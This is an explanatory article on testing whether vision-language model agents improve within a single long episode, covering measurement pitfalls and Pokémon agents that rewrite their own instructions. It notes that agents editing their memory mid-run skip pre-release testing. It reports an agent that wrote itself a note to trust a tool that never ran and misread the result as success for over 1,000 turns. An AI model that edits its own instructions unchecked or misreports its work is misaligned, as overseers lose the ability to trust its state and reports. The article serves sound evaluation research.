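# Can vision-language model agents improve themselves within a single long episode, and how is this tested?

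## What improvement within one episode means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. If software reads part of that text as commands, the model can operate a video game, a simulated robot or an office application. The model and this software together form an agent. The agent looks at the screen, chooses an action, looks at the result and chooses again, often for thousands of steps. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have tested whether such an agent gets better at its task during a single run, without anyone retraining the model or restarting the environment.

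Pokémon Red is a common test. In this role-playing game, the player explores a map of towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and earns badges by beating gym leaders. In *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a screenshot and a text map of the visible tiles at each step, and responds with button presses. The text map compensates for the weak spatial reasoning of current VLMs and contains no walkthrough or route.

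After 6,000 steps of the game, this agent might have two badges, notes it wrote on which cave leads nowhere and which attacks work on the next leader, and a short program it saved to walk the character across a town. It would also have stronger creatures and more money than it had at the start. If it then earns the third badge faster than the second, the notes or the stronger creatures could be the reason. The main difficulty in this research is telling those two explanations apart.

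### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. At each turn it collects the current observation, adds some recent history and any stored notes that seem relevant, and sends them to the model. The model returns text, usually reasoning followed by a command. The harness executes the command and starts the next turn. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also have the harness break repetitive loops and check the work before the agent stops.

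A model's context window is the limited amount of text and images it can take in at once. Thousands of screenshots exceed it, so the harness drops or condenses older steps. Anything the agent will need later has to go into persistent memory, a store of notes, facts or skills outside the window. Many harnesses also include a critic, which is a model or program that judges the agent's behaviour and returns feedback.

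As a formula, the action at step $t$ is a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_t, h_t, M_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, the numbers learned in training. The observation is $o_t$, the part of the run's history still in the window is $h_t$, and the contents of memory are $M_t$. *VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* (Sarch, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same expression but also conditions on the task instruction. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of agentic reasoning that a single memory state can replace the whole history. Keeping the two separate is useful here because history accumulates automatically, while a person, a program or the model has to choose what goes into memory.

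With frozen weights, $\theta$ is the same at the last step as at the first. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, expresses this as an update rule. An update $U$ takes the weights, the stored state $s$ and new experience $e$, and in the frozen case it returns

$$U(\theta, s, e) = (\theta, s')$$

so that only the stored state changes. That state can hold more than notes. The agent of Karten and colleagues can edit its system prompt (its standing instructions), its sub-agents (helper modules for jobs such as battles), its skills (reusable routines, some of them executable code) and its memory. A new skill widens what the agent can do in one move, so it matters in a different way from a new fact.

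The distinction between harness improvement and weight training is slightly less clear for robots. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies training a robot's control policy as harness improvement because the large model stays fixed and the policy is one of its tools. On a strict reading of "frozen weights", this is weight training, since some learned parameters have changed.

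### A definition

An episode is one run in an environment, from a starting state to an end, with no reset. An agent improves within an episode when experience from earlier in that episode raises its expected performance.

The word "caused" calls for a comparison. Take the environment exactly as it stands at step $t$ and place two agents in it. One keeps everything it has accumulated. The other has the same weights and the same original harness, but none of the experience. Both play on with the same budget, and the improvement is the difference in what they can expect to score:

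$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid x_t, h_t, M_t] - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid x_t, h_0, M_0]$$

The environment state is $x_t$, and $G_t$ is the score earned between step $t$ and a fixed later step. The history $h_0$ is empty, and $M_0$ is the initial memory.

A hypothetical agent earns one badge in its first 6,000 steps and, from there, averages two more in the next 6,000. Its score curve would show the rate doubling. A blank agent loaded into the same saved game averages 1.6 badges over those next 6,000 steps. The improvement is therefore 0.4 of a badge, and the other 0.6 of the apparent gain came from stronger creatures, open roads or an easier stretch of the game. The part due to the order, difficulty or scoring of the task is called a task-structure effect.

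$\Delta_t$ can be negative, because an agent that reads a wrong note at every step may do worse than one with no notes. It also depends on how many steps after $t$ are counted, since the blank agent starts gathering its own experience at step $t$ and may catch up. $\Delta_t$ is an average because models sample their outputs and games involve luck, so a single continuation from each agent is weak evidence of its value.

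One could fairly object that this definition treats remembering as improvement. The blank agent doesn't know what it was doing or which door it had already tried, and part of the gap comes from the time it takes to recover that information. The definition still includes this part, along with knowledge that would be useless anywhere else, such as which drawer holds the key. An experimenter who wants a narrower definition can give the blank agent a short summary of the current situation and measure the remaining gap.

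Under this definition, having notes does not by itself count as improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* makes this point about benchmarks with persistent state, which lets work continue across sessions but does not show that the agent becomes more capable through experience.

### Four things that share a name

Papers use "self-improvement" and "self-evolution" loosely, and *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) notes that "self-evolution" has covered many different concepts. Four of these concepts need to be distinguished.

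*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent correcting a single mistake. The agent wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, an item that doesn't exist in the game. The attempt produced an error message, and in the next round the model rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. If no record of the correction remains in the context or in memory, the agent can make the same error again an hour later.

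Improving during one episode means that a lesson stays with the agent and affects later decisions in the same run. The smart-home agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) has an evaluator that scores the run after each action. A score of zero triggers a written reflection, which goes into a memory of at most three entries, and the agent sees those entries at every later step of the episode. This gives the agent a way to improve within the episode, but whether it does improve has to be measured.

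When an agent improves across resets, the environment goes back to its start and only the notes carry over. In *EvoTest* (2025), an agent attempts the same task repeatedly. After each episode, a second agent reads the full transcript and revises the first agent's prompt, memory, settings and tool routines.

Sarch and colleagues updated the weights $\theta$ of an open model, Qwen2-VL, by fine-tuning it on examples their agent had collected. Its success rate on a set of web tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.2%. Because the weights now store what the model learned, it doesn't need notes in the prompt to use it.

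Timing and medium are separate matters, so these categories can overlap. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that temporarily updates the weights for a single hard input and then restores the old ones. The survey's main division is between learning during a task and learning between tasks, which is close to the distinction between one episode and several but not identical. It cites Reflexion, a 2023 method, as an example of learning during a task because its written reflections serve further attempts at the same problem. But the environment restarts before each attempt, so Reflexion improves across episodes by the definition above.

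### Early systems

The idea of a model improving its work through its own written feedback developed in the spring of 2023. *Self-Refine* (2023) used separate prompts to have one model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it, repeating the last two steps until a stopping condition was met. The method needed no training. The model had no persistent world to act in, so the method counts as correction of single outputs.

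In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent carries written feedback from one attempt at a task to the next. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model call writes a reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads up to three of these reflections on its next try. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the attempt ends and the environment resets if the agent repeats an action with the same result for more than three cycles or takes more than 30 actions.

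Over 12 trials, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks. The comparison agent, which also got resets and fresh attempts but no reflections, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Extra attempts alone therefore do not explain the result, so it is good evidence that the agent improved between runs.

Voyager came closer to improvement within a run. Its agent explored one continuing Minecraft world, where GPT-4 proposed tasks, wrote programs to carry them out and, in a separate role as critic, judged whether each had worked. Programs that passed went into a skill library for later use. To test the library, Wang and colleagues ran the agent without it. The full agent took an average of 21 rounds of prompting to reach iron tools, compared with 29 without the library. It was slower to reach stone tools, taking 11 rounds compared with 9. One of the three runs with the library reached diamond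 tools, and none of the three runs without it did.

This is suggestive, but each condition had only three runs, and the two versions diverged from the first step instead of starting from a shared later state. The clearer result came after a reset, so it shows improvement across episodes. Starting in a new world with an empty inventory, the agent with its old library made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts and averaged 19 rounds. The version without a library succeeded in two of three and averaged 36 rounds. Voyager also received the game state as text through a programming interface, so it was not a vision-language agent.

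Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *JARVIS-1*, gave a Minecraft agent images and a memory of successful plans, indexed by the task and by what the agent saw at the time. They reported that performance on long tasks kept rising as game time increased, with no further training. Some of that gain may be within-episode improvement, but a longer game also gives an agent more time to finish. In the self-improvement scheme, several copies of the agent also ran in parallel to fill the memory, so a gain from their pooled experience cannot be attributed to one agent's experience in one run.

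In-Context Abstraction Learning, a method by Sarch and colleagues, improved the agent between runs. A VLM corrected a flawed demonstration, added notes on causes and subgoals, and then tried it out while a person watched. When an action failed, the person explained why, the environment reset to a suitable point, and the agent tried again. The agent stored successful examples in a library for later tasks. In the second half of the demonstrations, it needed 38.8% fewer environment steps and 71.6% less human feedback per example than in the first half. The learning process therefore became more efficient with experience, though it relied on human teachers and resets.

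None of these systems isolated improvement within a single run. Later systems, including Continual Harness, edit their own instructions and skills while the game continues.

### Why the answer matters

Many agents outside the laboratory cannot start over. Karten and colleagues give long-running coding agents, robots and operations work as cases where resets are difficult or unavailable. A robot that breaks a glass in a kitchen, for example, has to carry on with the glass broken. Learning that depends on fresh attempts is of little use to such an agent during the job. The lack of resets also makes improvement within an episode hard to study where it matters most, because researchers cannot start two agents from an identical state, as they can by loading a saved state in a game emulator.

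Safety testing gives another reason. Tests before release cover the agent's weights together with its starting memory $M_0$. Thousands of steps later, the agent is acting on $M_t$, which nobody has tested. Changes to a harness can do damage even when the model stays the same. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of dozens of harness releases, in which manual tuning often stalled or made the agent worse at earlier tasks.

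The usual safeguard is to test an edit before it takes effect. In Shah and Kathrotia's scheme, an edit is accepted only if the changed code runs and the agent does no worse on a separate set of validation tasks. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* likewise makes reliable reuse depend on held-out cases and on checks independent of whatever proposed the change. An agent that rewrites its notes during a live run skips such a test unless its designers build one in, and the model that proposes the edit is often the one that will act on it.

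## Why a rising score does not by itself show learning

Few experiments measure $\Delta_t$ directly. Most record a score while the agent works. The score usually goes up, but this can happen without any learning. If an agent's harness deletes its history and notes after every attempt, its chance of succeeding at a given task from a given state is the same in the last hour as in the first, so $\Delta_t$ is always zero. The invented figures below show several ways this agent's score can still rise.

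### Repeated luck and running totals

Suppose the agent plays a mini-game again and again, and each attempt is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. Its average is 50 and stays there. An experimenter who plots the best-so-far score, the highest reached up to each point, gets a different picture. The expected best of $k$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1,\dots,X_k)] = \frac{100k}{k+1}$$

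which is 50 after one attempt, 67 after two, 75 after three and about 86 after six. The curve climbs quickly and then levels off, much as people expect a learning curve to do.

An agent's best score can be far above its average even when it retains nothing between episodes. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents play 20 newly designed text games for five or ten episodes each. In one condition, the harness deleted the dialogue after each episode so that nothing could carry over. In that condition, the agent using Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 on a normalised scale, but its best episodes averaged 54.7. With Claude Opus 5, the figures were 36.6 and 53.4. From the first episodes to the last, the two agents' scores changed by +0.3 and −5.1 respectively. A chart of best scores would have shown a gain of roughly 20 points for each agent, but that gain came from variation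 between episodes.

How fast should luck alone raise a best-so-far score? Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, derived an answer that doesn't depend on how a task is scored. If $n+m$ attempts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the highest of them all is equally likely to be any one. The best of $n$ therefore beats the best of $m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn win probabilities into rating points, that is a gap of

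$$400\log_{10}(n/m)$$

so ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points. An agent has to climb faster than this before its curve is evidence of anything beyond more tries. In building the curves for single agents, Liu, Mang and colleagues also left out comparisons between two moments of the same run, because the later best-so-far score can never lose.

Running totals of badges, opened areas and completed quests also cannot fall. If the non-learning agent earns a badge every 2,000 steps on average, it has about three at step 6,000 and six at step 12,000, even though it has not improved. The time taken to earn each new badge is more informative than the total, but it also depends on how hard that badge is to get.

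### The order of difficulty

An agent that learns nothing during an episode can still appear to improve if the later subtasks are easier. For example, an agent might retry each of ten subtasks until it succeeds, with a fixed chance of success per try of 20% on the first five and 50% on the last five. The expected number of tries is one divided by the chance of success, so the first five take 5 tries each on average and the last five take 2. The agent therefore needs about 25 tries for the first half and 10 for the second, and appears to have become two and a half times as fast. If the subtasks came in reverse order, the same agent would appear to be getting worse.

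Games don't get harder at a steady rate. In Pokémon Red, a long cave lies between the first and second badges, so an agent that gets lost in caves will look slow there and quick afterwards. Collections of separate tasks can also get harder or easier along the way. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the pass rate of a web-browsing agent without any memory on a standard benchmark in its default order. The rate started near 75% and fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. If the tasks had been in reverse order, the same agent would have seemed to improve.

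### Runs that drop out

Many games and benchmarks end a run when the agent fails. Suppose half the runs start from a saved game with a strong creature and pass each stage with probability 0.9, while the other half start with a weak one and pass with probability 0.3. At the first stage, 60% of all runs pass. The survivors are mostly strong: 45 strong runs and 15 weak ones out of every 100 that began. At the second stage the pass rate is therefore

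$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

and by the third stage nine in ten of the survivors are strong, which gives 84%. A chart of the pass rate by stage goes from 60% to 75% to 84%, though no run ever got better at anything.

*Continual Learning Exam* has the structure that makes this possible. Each of its 120 professional tasks is a ladder of five levels, a failure ends the task, and the levels not reached count as failed. From the published pass rates for its best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, one can work out how the system did on the levels it actually reached. These are the results with one submission per level:

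| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate among all 120 | Pass rate among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 49% | 62% |
| 3 | 59 | 45 | 38% | 76% |
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 20% | 80% |

The fourth column can only go down, whatever the agent learns. The last column rises unevenly from 62% at the second level to 80% (24 of 30 tasks) at the fifth. That rise may not reflect learning, because the tasks that reached level 5 are the ones that suited this system best, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

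The same problem has come up in a debate about how long agents can work before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need to do it. Later curve fits suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on, and Ord adopted that view in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curves can't support that view, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same declining curve. The riskiest tasks fail early and leave the safer ones behind. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s.

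Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. In the invented example, this means comparing pairs of runs that start from the same saved game. If the runs differ only in their starting creature, both members of a pair pass the first stage 45% of the time, the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.3^2$. If instead all runs were alike and really improved from 60% to 75% to 84%, both would pass the first stage $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the time. The two cases can therefore be distinguished by comparing pairs, even though their pass rates by stage are identical. This works only if a repeat run shares whatever made the first one easy or hard. If the runs diverged because of a lucky find ten minutes in, the experimenter would have to save the game after the find and repeat from there.

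### Resources already gathered

Stronger creatures and open roads, or in a software task a program that already half works, make later success easier whatever the agent remembers. To separate position from experience, an experimenter can save an early and a late state and run each of them with an empty and a full memory. The next table gives invented success rates on some standard challenge, this time for an agent that does learn a little:

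| | Empty memory | Full memory |
|---|---|---|
| Early state | 20% | 30% |
| Late state | 50% | 62% |

An ordinary run starts in the early state with an empty memory (top left) and ends in the late state with notes (bottom right), and its success rate rises by 42 points. Moving the agent from the early to the late state with its memory still empty accounts for 30 of those points, and the notes add the other 12. The non-learning agent would have the same success rate with or without notes in each state, but its score would still rise by 30 points over the run.

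We could also count in the other order, where the notes add 10 points in the early state and the change of state then adds 32. The two orders give different answers because the notes are worth slightly more late in the game, which could happen if some of them are about places the agent couldn't reach before. $\Delta_t$ compares both agents from the late state, so the improvement here is 12 points.

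Learning may still have contributed to the 30 points, for example if good notes were the reason the agent collected strong creatures so quickly. $\Delta_t$ measures only the benefit of experience from step $t$ onwards, and by then earlier benefits have already turned into resources. Measuring those as well would require comparing whole runs with and without memory from the start.

### Prior knowledge and extra computation

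A VLM's training data includes a great deal about popular games. If it covers the fourth gym of a game better than the first cave, an agent that isn't learning will still progress faster when it reaches the gym. An agent's notes can be misleading for the same reason. After losing a battle, an agent may write down that water attacks beat rock creatures and win from then on, but it could have learned the rule from the battle or remembered it from a walkthrough. To address this, Li, Qiu and colleagues gave their games hidden rules that no model is likely to have encountered. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. Researchers who use Pokémon Red can't do this without altering the game, but comparing two agents with the same weights cancels most of the advantage, since both were trained on the same walkthroughs.

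A score can also rise because the agent gets more computation as the run goes on. Some harnesses call a critic, allow longer reasoning or permit another try when the agent gets stuck. If a non-learning agent succeeds 40% of the time with one try, it succeeds 64% of the time with two independent tries and 78% with three. In *Continual Learning Exam*, a second set of runs gave each agent diagnostic feedback after a failed submission and let it submit once more. The share of levels passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. Because the agents got the feedback and the extra attempt together, the result doesn't show how much the feedback helped. A second submission without feedback would have been a useful comparison.

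### When harder stages hide a real gain

The errors so far all make an agent look better than it is, but a score curve can also make an agent look worse. Suppose the ten subtasks again come with the easy ones first, and the agent's notes raise its success rate on the hard ones from 20% to 25%. It needs 10 tries for the first half and 20 for the second, so its score rises half as fast in the second half. Without the notes, the second half would have taken 25 tries, so the notes reduced the number of tries by a fifth.

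*Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent drew characters in a curriculum of batches. One version with memory succeeded on 35.6% of first attempts overall but only 22.0% in the last six batches. A control without memory drew the same characters and succeeded on 15.0% in those batches, so memory added 7 points there, compared with 2.8 points over the whole curriculum. The drop in the first version's score therefore does not by itself show that the agent was getting worse.

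A longer task can be harder even when the steps are the same. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for a series of steps, then for twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. An agent in the middle of a long run may therefore have to learn something just to keep its score from falling.

Averages over many runs can also hide progress when some of the runs stop early. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks in which an agent keeps improving software or a model. About two thirds of the runs ended because the agent decided to stop, typically after a third of the time allowed. The benchmark carries the last scores from these runs forward, which flattens the average curve. Zheng and colleagues attributed 28% of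 the late flattening to these early endings. The two models that stopped earliest ranked lowest in gain per hour allotted but highest in gain per hour worked.

### Fresh starts with the same budget

A restart control spends the long run's total budget on several fresh attempts, with nothing carried over between them, and keeps the best result. This accounts for the extra chances a long run has to get a lucky score. If the long run contains six attempts at the mini-game, it has to beat the 86 that six independent attempts would reach, rather than the 50 of a single attempt.

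However, restarting discards resources as well as experience, so this control is misleading when progress accumulates. Suppose an agent that does not learn must clear five stages in order, with a 50% chance per try and ten tries in total. In one continuous run, where it keeps its progress after a failed try, it finishes 62% of the time. If the tries are split into two fresh runs of five, it can finish a run only by succeeding on every try, and the chance that either run finishes is 6%. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks, reports that continuous experience outperformed independent restarts, but retained progress could explain some of that advantage.

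An agent that learns during a long session can still do worse than one that is restarted several times. Liu, Mang and colleagues suggest that agents settle on an approach early and have trouble abandoning it, so they spend extra time refining a mediocre idea. On a packing puzzle, the researchers divided 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in different ways. Three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. The long session gave the agent ample opportunity to learn but still lost, perhaps because three sessions allowed three chances at a good opening idea. The length of the restarted sessions also matters, since comparing the long session only with the ten short ones would have favored continuous work.

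### Erasing the memory

The memory-erasure test applies the definition of $\Delta_t$ by continuing a saved run twice, once with the agent's experience and once without it. Gathered resources, the order of difficulty and selection between runs then do not affect the comparison, provided that each run is counted in both conditions.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on AutoLab with seven models in *Beyond Final Scores*. Near the midpoint of a run, they restarted the harness, deleted the agent's notes and removed the comments from its code, where some models had recorded findings. This left only the unfinished solution. They then compared the next solution saved by the restarted agent with the next one saved by the agent that kept its experience, scoring both from 0 to 1. Experience raised the average score by 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, with most of the other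 models in between. For Kimi K2.7 Code, experience helped on 17 tasks and hurt on 10, but the average change was −0.013 because a few incomplete versions scored zero.

This is good evidence that coding agents can improve within a run. However, Li, Yang and colleagues looked only at the next saved version, because the agent without memory would soon start to rebuild what it had lost. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the advantage lasts. The test may also underestimate the advantage, because both agents inherited the code, and a well-chosen setting in it embodies something the agent learned. A VLM agent can leave similar traces in its world, for instance by sorting objects into particular boxes. On the other hand, part of the restarted agent's deficit is lost orientation rather than lost learning. The analysis also excludes four of the 36 tasks because some runs had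 no later version to compare, which reintroduces a little selection bias.

Erasing notes between tasks tests a broader question, whether notes from earlier tasks help with later ones. *Continual Learning Exam* lets notes carry over from one professional task to the next, but states that it has not run the comparison that would show how much they help. That comparison would reset the harness to its initial knowledge before each task and keep the model, feedback and budgets unchanged.

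### Shuffled order and repeated probes

If subtasks are independent, the experimenter can randomize their order for each run so that every position in the sequence has the same average difficulty. In the example with ten subtasks, the non-learning agent would need 17.5 tries on average for each half, and its curve would be flat. Any remaining slope must come from something that changes during the run, which could be either the resources the agent has gathered or its knowledge.

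Shuffling the tasks also changes what an agent can learn from them. An agent may need the easy tasks first to write notes that help with the hard ones. Ye and colleagues found that a memory method that gained 1.5 points in the default order lost 4.5 when they shuffled the tasks. The original gain could still be real if the method works only when the tasks come in a helpful order. In a game like Pokémon Red, where completing one part opens the next, most shuffling is impossible.

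Repeated matched probes avoid that limitation. At regular intervals, the experimenter copies the agent's memory into a fixed saved game and lets the agent attempt a standard challenge, such as a particular battle. The experimenter then deletes the copy so that practice on one probe can't help on the next. Difficulty and resources are identical at every probe, so the non-learning agent's score stays flat. Using a new challenge each time reduces the risk of leakage, but the experimenter then has to show that the challenges are equally hard.

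A probe detects only the knowledge it tests, so an agent that has learned its way around a cave will show no gain when tested in a battle. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) paired stored memories with relevant questions, similar control questions and random questions. A memory helped in 36.0% of the relevant pairings, compared with 6.8% of the control pairings and 9.4% of the random ones, so a probe chosen at random would have missed most of the benefit. The control questions also help show whether the memory's content caused the gain, since a memory that improved all answers equally would probably be working through something else.

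### Notes without useful content

Adding notes to a prompt makes it longer, changes its tone and leaves less room for screenshots. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of the notes' content by replacing the notes with irrelevant text of equal length. An agent that is not learning from the notes should do as well with the real notes as with the replacement.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) included a control of this sort in tests of coding agents on 111 tasks, replacing useful experience with a passage of everyday sentences. With this passage, three models solved 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks than with no memory. The differences were small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that extra text alone helps an agent succeed. The model GLM-5 did take fewer steps with the irrelevant passage. It took 77.1 steps per task without memory, 69.3 with the passage and 66.2 with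 real experience, so most of what looks like a gain in efficiency from experience came without any useful information. The passage was the same for every task, so it could not match the length of each set of notes it replaced.

Individual models can react to irrelevant text in odd ways. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a memory about houseplants and looked at which news outlets they cited. On average, the memory had no detectable effect. One model cited right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often, but with six models and five outcomes, a couple of results like this could easily occur by chance.

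Comparing the agent's notes with irrelevant text can't show whether the useful content in the notes is new, because notes that only repeated what the model already knew would also do better than irrelevant text. The agent given irrelevant text should also get a short summary of its current situation, as the blank agent can.

### Equal computation and many seeds

A comparison at equal compute gives both agents the same total of tokens, model calls or money. The total has to include the calls that critics and refiners make, and whatever the agent uses to write and search its memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends tracking performance against this kind of cumulative budget on tasks kept separate from those the agent learned from. Equal budgets rule out the explanation that the agent tried more often or thought for longer, but they don't rule out explanations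 based on resources or difficulty. The choice of unit can also change which agent does better, because an agent with long notes reads more tokens per step, so two agents with equal tokens will take different numbers of steps.

An agent may use less time than its budget allows. Zheng and colleagues replayed their recorded runs under a rule that started a fresh run whenever the agent quit early. Scores on AutoLab rose by 4.4 points out of 100 at the same official budget, because the fresh runs used time that the original agents had left over. Comparing restarts with one long run at the same official budget would therefore give the restarts credit for time the long run didn't use.

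All of these comparisons need repeated runs, usually many. In the invented table above, experience raised success in the late state from 50% to 62%. With 20 continuations in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so a 12-point gap could easily be chance. The gap would be twice its standard error with about 135 continuations in each condition. Real gains are often smaller. *VibeMemBench* used 444 runs per condition for each of five models. The largest gain from useful experience was 4.5 points, and none of the gains was clearly distinguishable from zero.

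Continuations from one saved game all share a single set of notes, so repeating them isn't enough. An early accident can put a bad rule into those notes and affect every continuation. Ye and colleagues ran two memory methods three times each on 12 groups of web tasks. In 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task group, results varied more between identical runs than they did without memory. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 percentage points without memory to 7.8 with it. The experimenter therefore needs many complete runs from the start, each with its own memory, and several continuations from each.

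The reported score should be the average over repeated runs. Reporting only the best run reintroduces the luck that repetition is meant to remove, and it also narrows real differences between agents. Li, Yang and colleagues ran each model three times per task. The gap between their strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when they averaged the three runs and 0.122 when they took the best one.

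## Pokémon agents that rewrite their own instructions during play

Gemini Plays Pokémon began in 2025 as a livestream in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red. An independent software engineer built the harness. According to the project's page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the model received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it and some data from the game's memory. About every 100 actions, the harness replaced the recent messages with a summary. For difficult stretches, the model could call on two other copies of Gemini, one to plan routes and one to solve boulder puzzles. Every 25 turns, another copy acted as a critic, reviewing the last 100 actions and suggesting what to do next based on Gemini's knowledge of the game from training.

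During the first run, the developer kept changing the harness as the game went on. For example, the developer added the boulder specialist to deal with Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. The developer therefore did much of the learning in that run, by watching what the agent did badly and fixing it. The agent had no notebook of its own, although the page lists one as a possible later addition. The developer then started a second run from the beginning and promised not to intervene unless a system limitation left the agent stuck. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini took 406 hours to complete the game.

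The model took over much of the editing in the next game, Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow played on hard mode. Karten and colleagues replaced the hand-written specialists with general tools that let the model define its own sub-agents, write and run code, and edit a notepad. Without being asked, the model turned a loophole in one of these tools into a command for pressing a whole sequence of buttons, and later, in Pokémon Crystal, it wrote out a truth table in its notepad to solve a switch puzzle.

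The model kept editing throughout the Yellow Legacy run, mostly in a handful of navigation and battle components. Karten and colleagues extracted 14 structurally different versions of the battle sub-agent's instructions from turns 138,119 to 160,511. The earliest was a long chain of rules for rejecting bad moves. Four of the versions appeared within 11 turns of each other, and the last ones passed each decision to a set of named checks. This record shows that the agent kept changing its instructions, but not that the new versions were better. Karten and colleagues' evidence for improvement is that the agent finished its games.

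### Repeated attempts at the final battles

The battle instructions changed so often because the agent was stuck at the Elite Four, a series of four trainers whom the player must beat in a row before facing the Champion. A defeat sends the player back to the first trainer but does not reset the game, so all the attempts belong to one episode. Karten and colleagues give these totals:

| Opponent | Attempts | Result |
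|---|---|---|
| Lorelei | 18 | Reached Bruno at least 15 times |
| Bruno | 20 | Reached Agatha at least 12 times |
| Agatha | 18 | Reached Lance at least 12 times |
| Lance | 19 | Reached the Champion 4 times |
| Champion | 4 | Won on the fourth attempt |

The counts are rough, because the agent cannot have faced Bruno more often than Lorelei if it had to win each battle to reach the next. But Lance was clearly the main obstacle.

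Repeated attempts at the same battles within one run offer a rare chance to look for learning, because the opponents stay much the same. If the four wins over Lance all came after the major rewrites, that would support the idea that the rewrites helped, but the totals don't show the order. The totals are also compatible with no learning, since an agent with a constant 5% chance of getting through all five battles would have a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 19 attempts. The agent's creatures also gain strength from fighting, even in an attempt that ends in defeat. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could reload the saved game from before the first attempt and let the agent play it with its final battle instructions.

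The project's later successes are also hard to credit to self-editing because the underlying model changed. On Crystal, with the same harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was widest at a lighthouse, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions, while Gemini 3 Pro stepped into a pit it had first treated as a hazard and cleared the tower.

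### A tool that never ran

Some of the agent's edits made it worse. On 29 August 2025, about 11,000 turns after the last of the 14 battle versions, the Yellow Legacy agent decided to travel to the Power Plant using Fly, a move that carries the player to certain towns. It kept overshooting the right menu entry, so it deleted an older menu tool, wrote a new one called `fly_menu_navigator`, and added a note to its persistent memory that it must use the new tool and trust its output.

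To run the tool, the agent had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons to press. It put "Down" there instead. The harness ignored the tool, pressed Down and returned control, which the agent took as a sign that the tool was working correctly. It sent the same command 842 times in a loop that lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

The Power Plant was not on the menu because players cannot fly there. The agent realised this only when the cursor returned to the town where it had started, and the agent then walked instead. During the loop, it had written in a required self-assessment that it was "mindful of confirmation bias."

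This is what a negative $\Delta_t$ can look like. Without that memory, the agent might still have searched the wrong menu, but it would have had no standing instruction to trust a tool that was not running. Karten and colleagues also found that the agent created most of its tools within the first 50 to 200 turns of meeting a new obstacle. After 500 turns stuck, it stopped creating them and repeated itself.

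### How Continual Harness works

In Gemini Plays Pokémon, people who watched the stream repaired such failures between runs. Continual Harness automates these repairs with a Refiner, a model call that reads the agent's recent behaviour and edits the harness at fixed intervals.

A run from scratch begins with a generic system prompt and no stored notes, saved routines or sub-agents. At each step the emulator advances 120 frames, which gives animations and text time to finish. The agent then receives the screenshot at twice its original size, together with a text map of the visible area and a small margin around it. A full stop on the map stands for a walkable tile, a hash sign for a wall and an N for another character. The agent can press any of eight buttons or use its tools to edit the harness.

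After a warm-up period, the Refiner reads the log at a fixed interval, every 50 steps by default in the published code. It uses the same model as the agent. It looks for four signs of failure: walking in loops, failed tool calls, stalled objectives, and places the agent should have explored but didn't. Then it makes four passes over the harness.

In the first pass, the Refiner rewrites the system prompt in response to these failures. In the second, it creates sub-agents for recurring multi-step jobs, corrects those that have failed and deletes those that haven't helped. In the third, it turns successful sequences of actions into reusable skills and repairs skill code that has crashed. Finally, it adds missing facts to memory, updates old ones and lowers the priority of notes about areas the agent has left.

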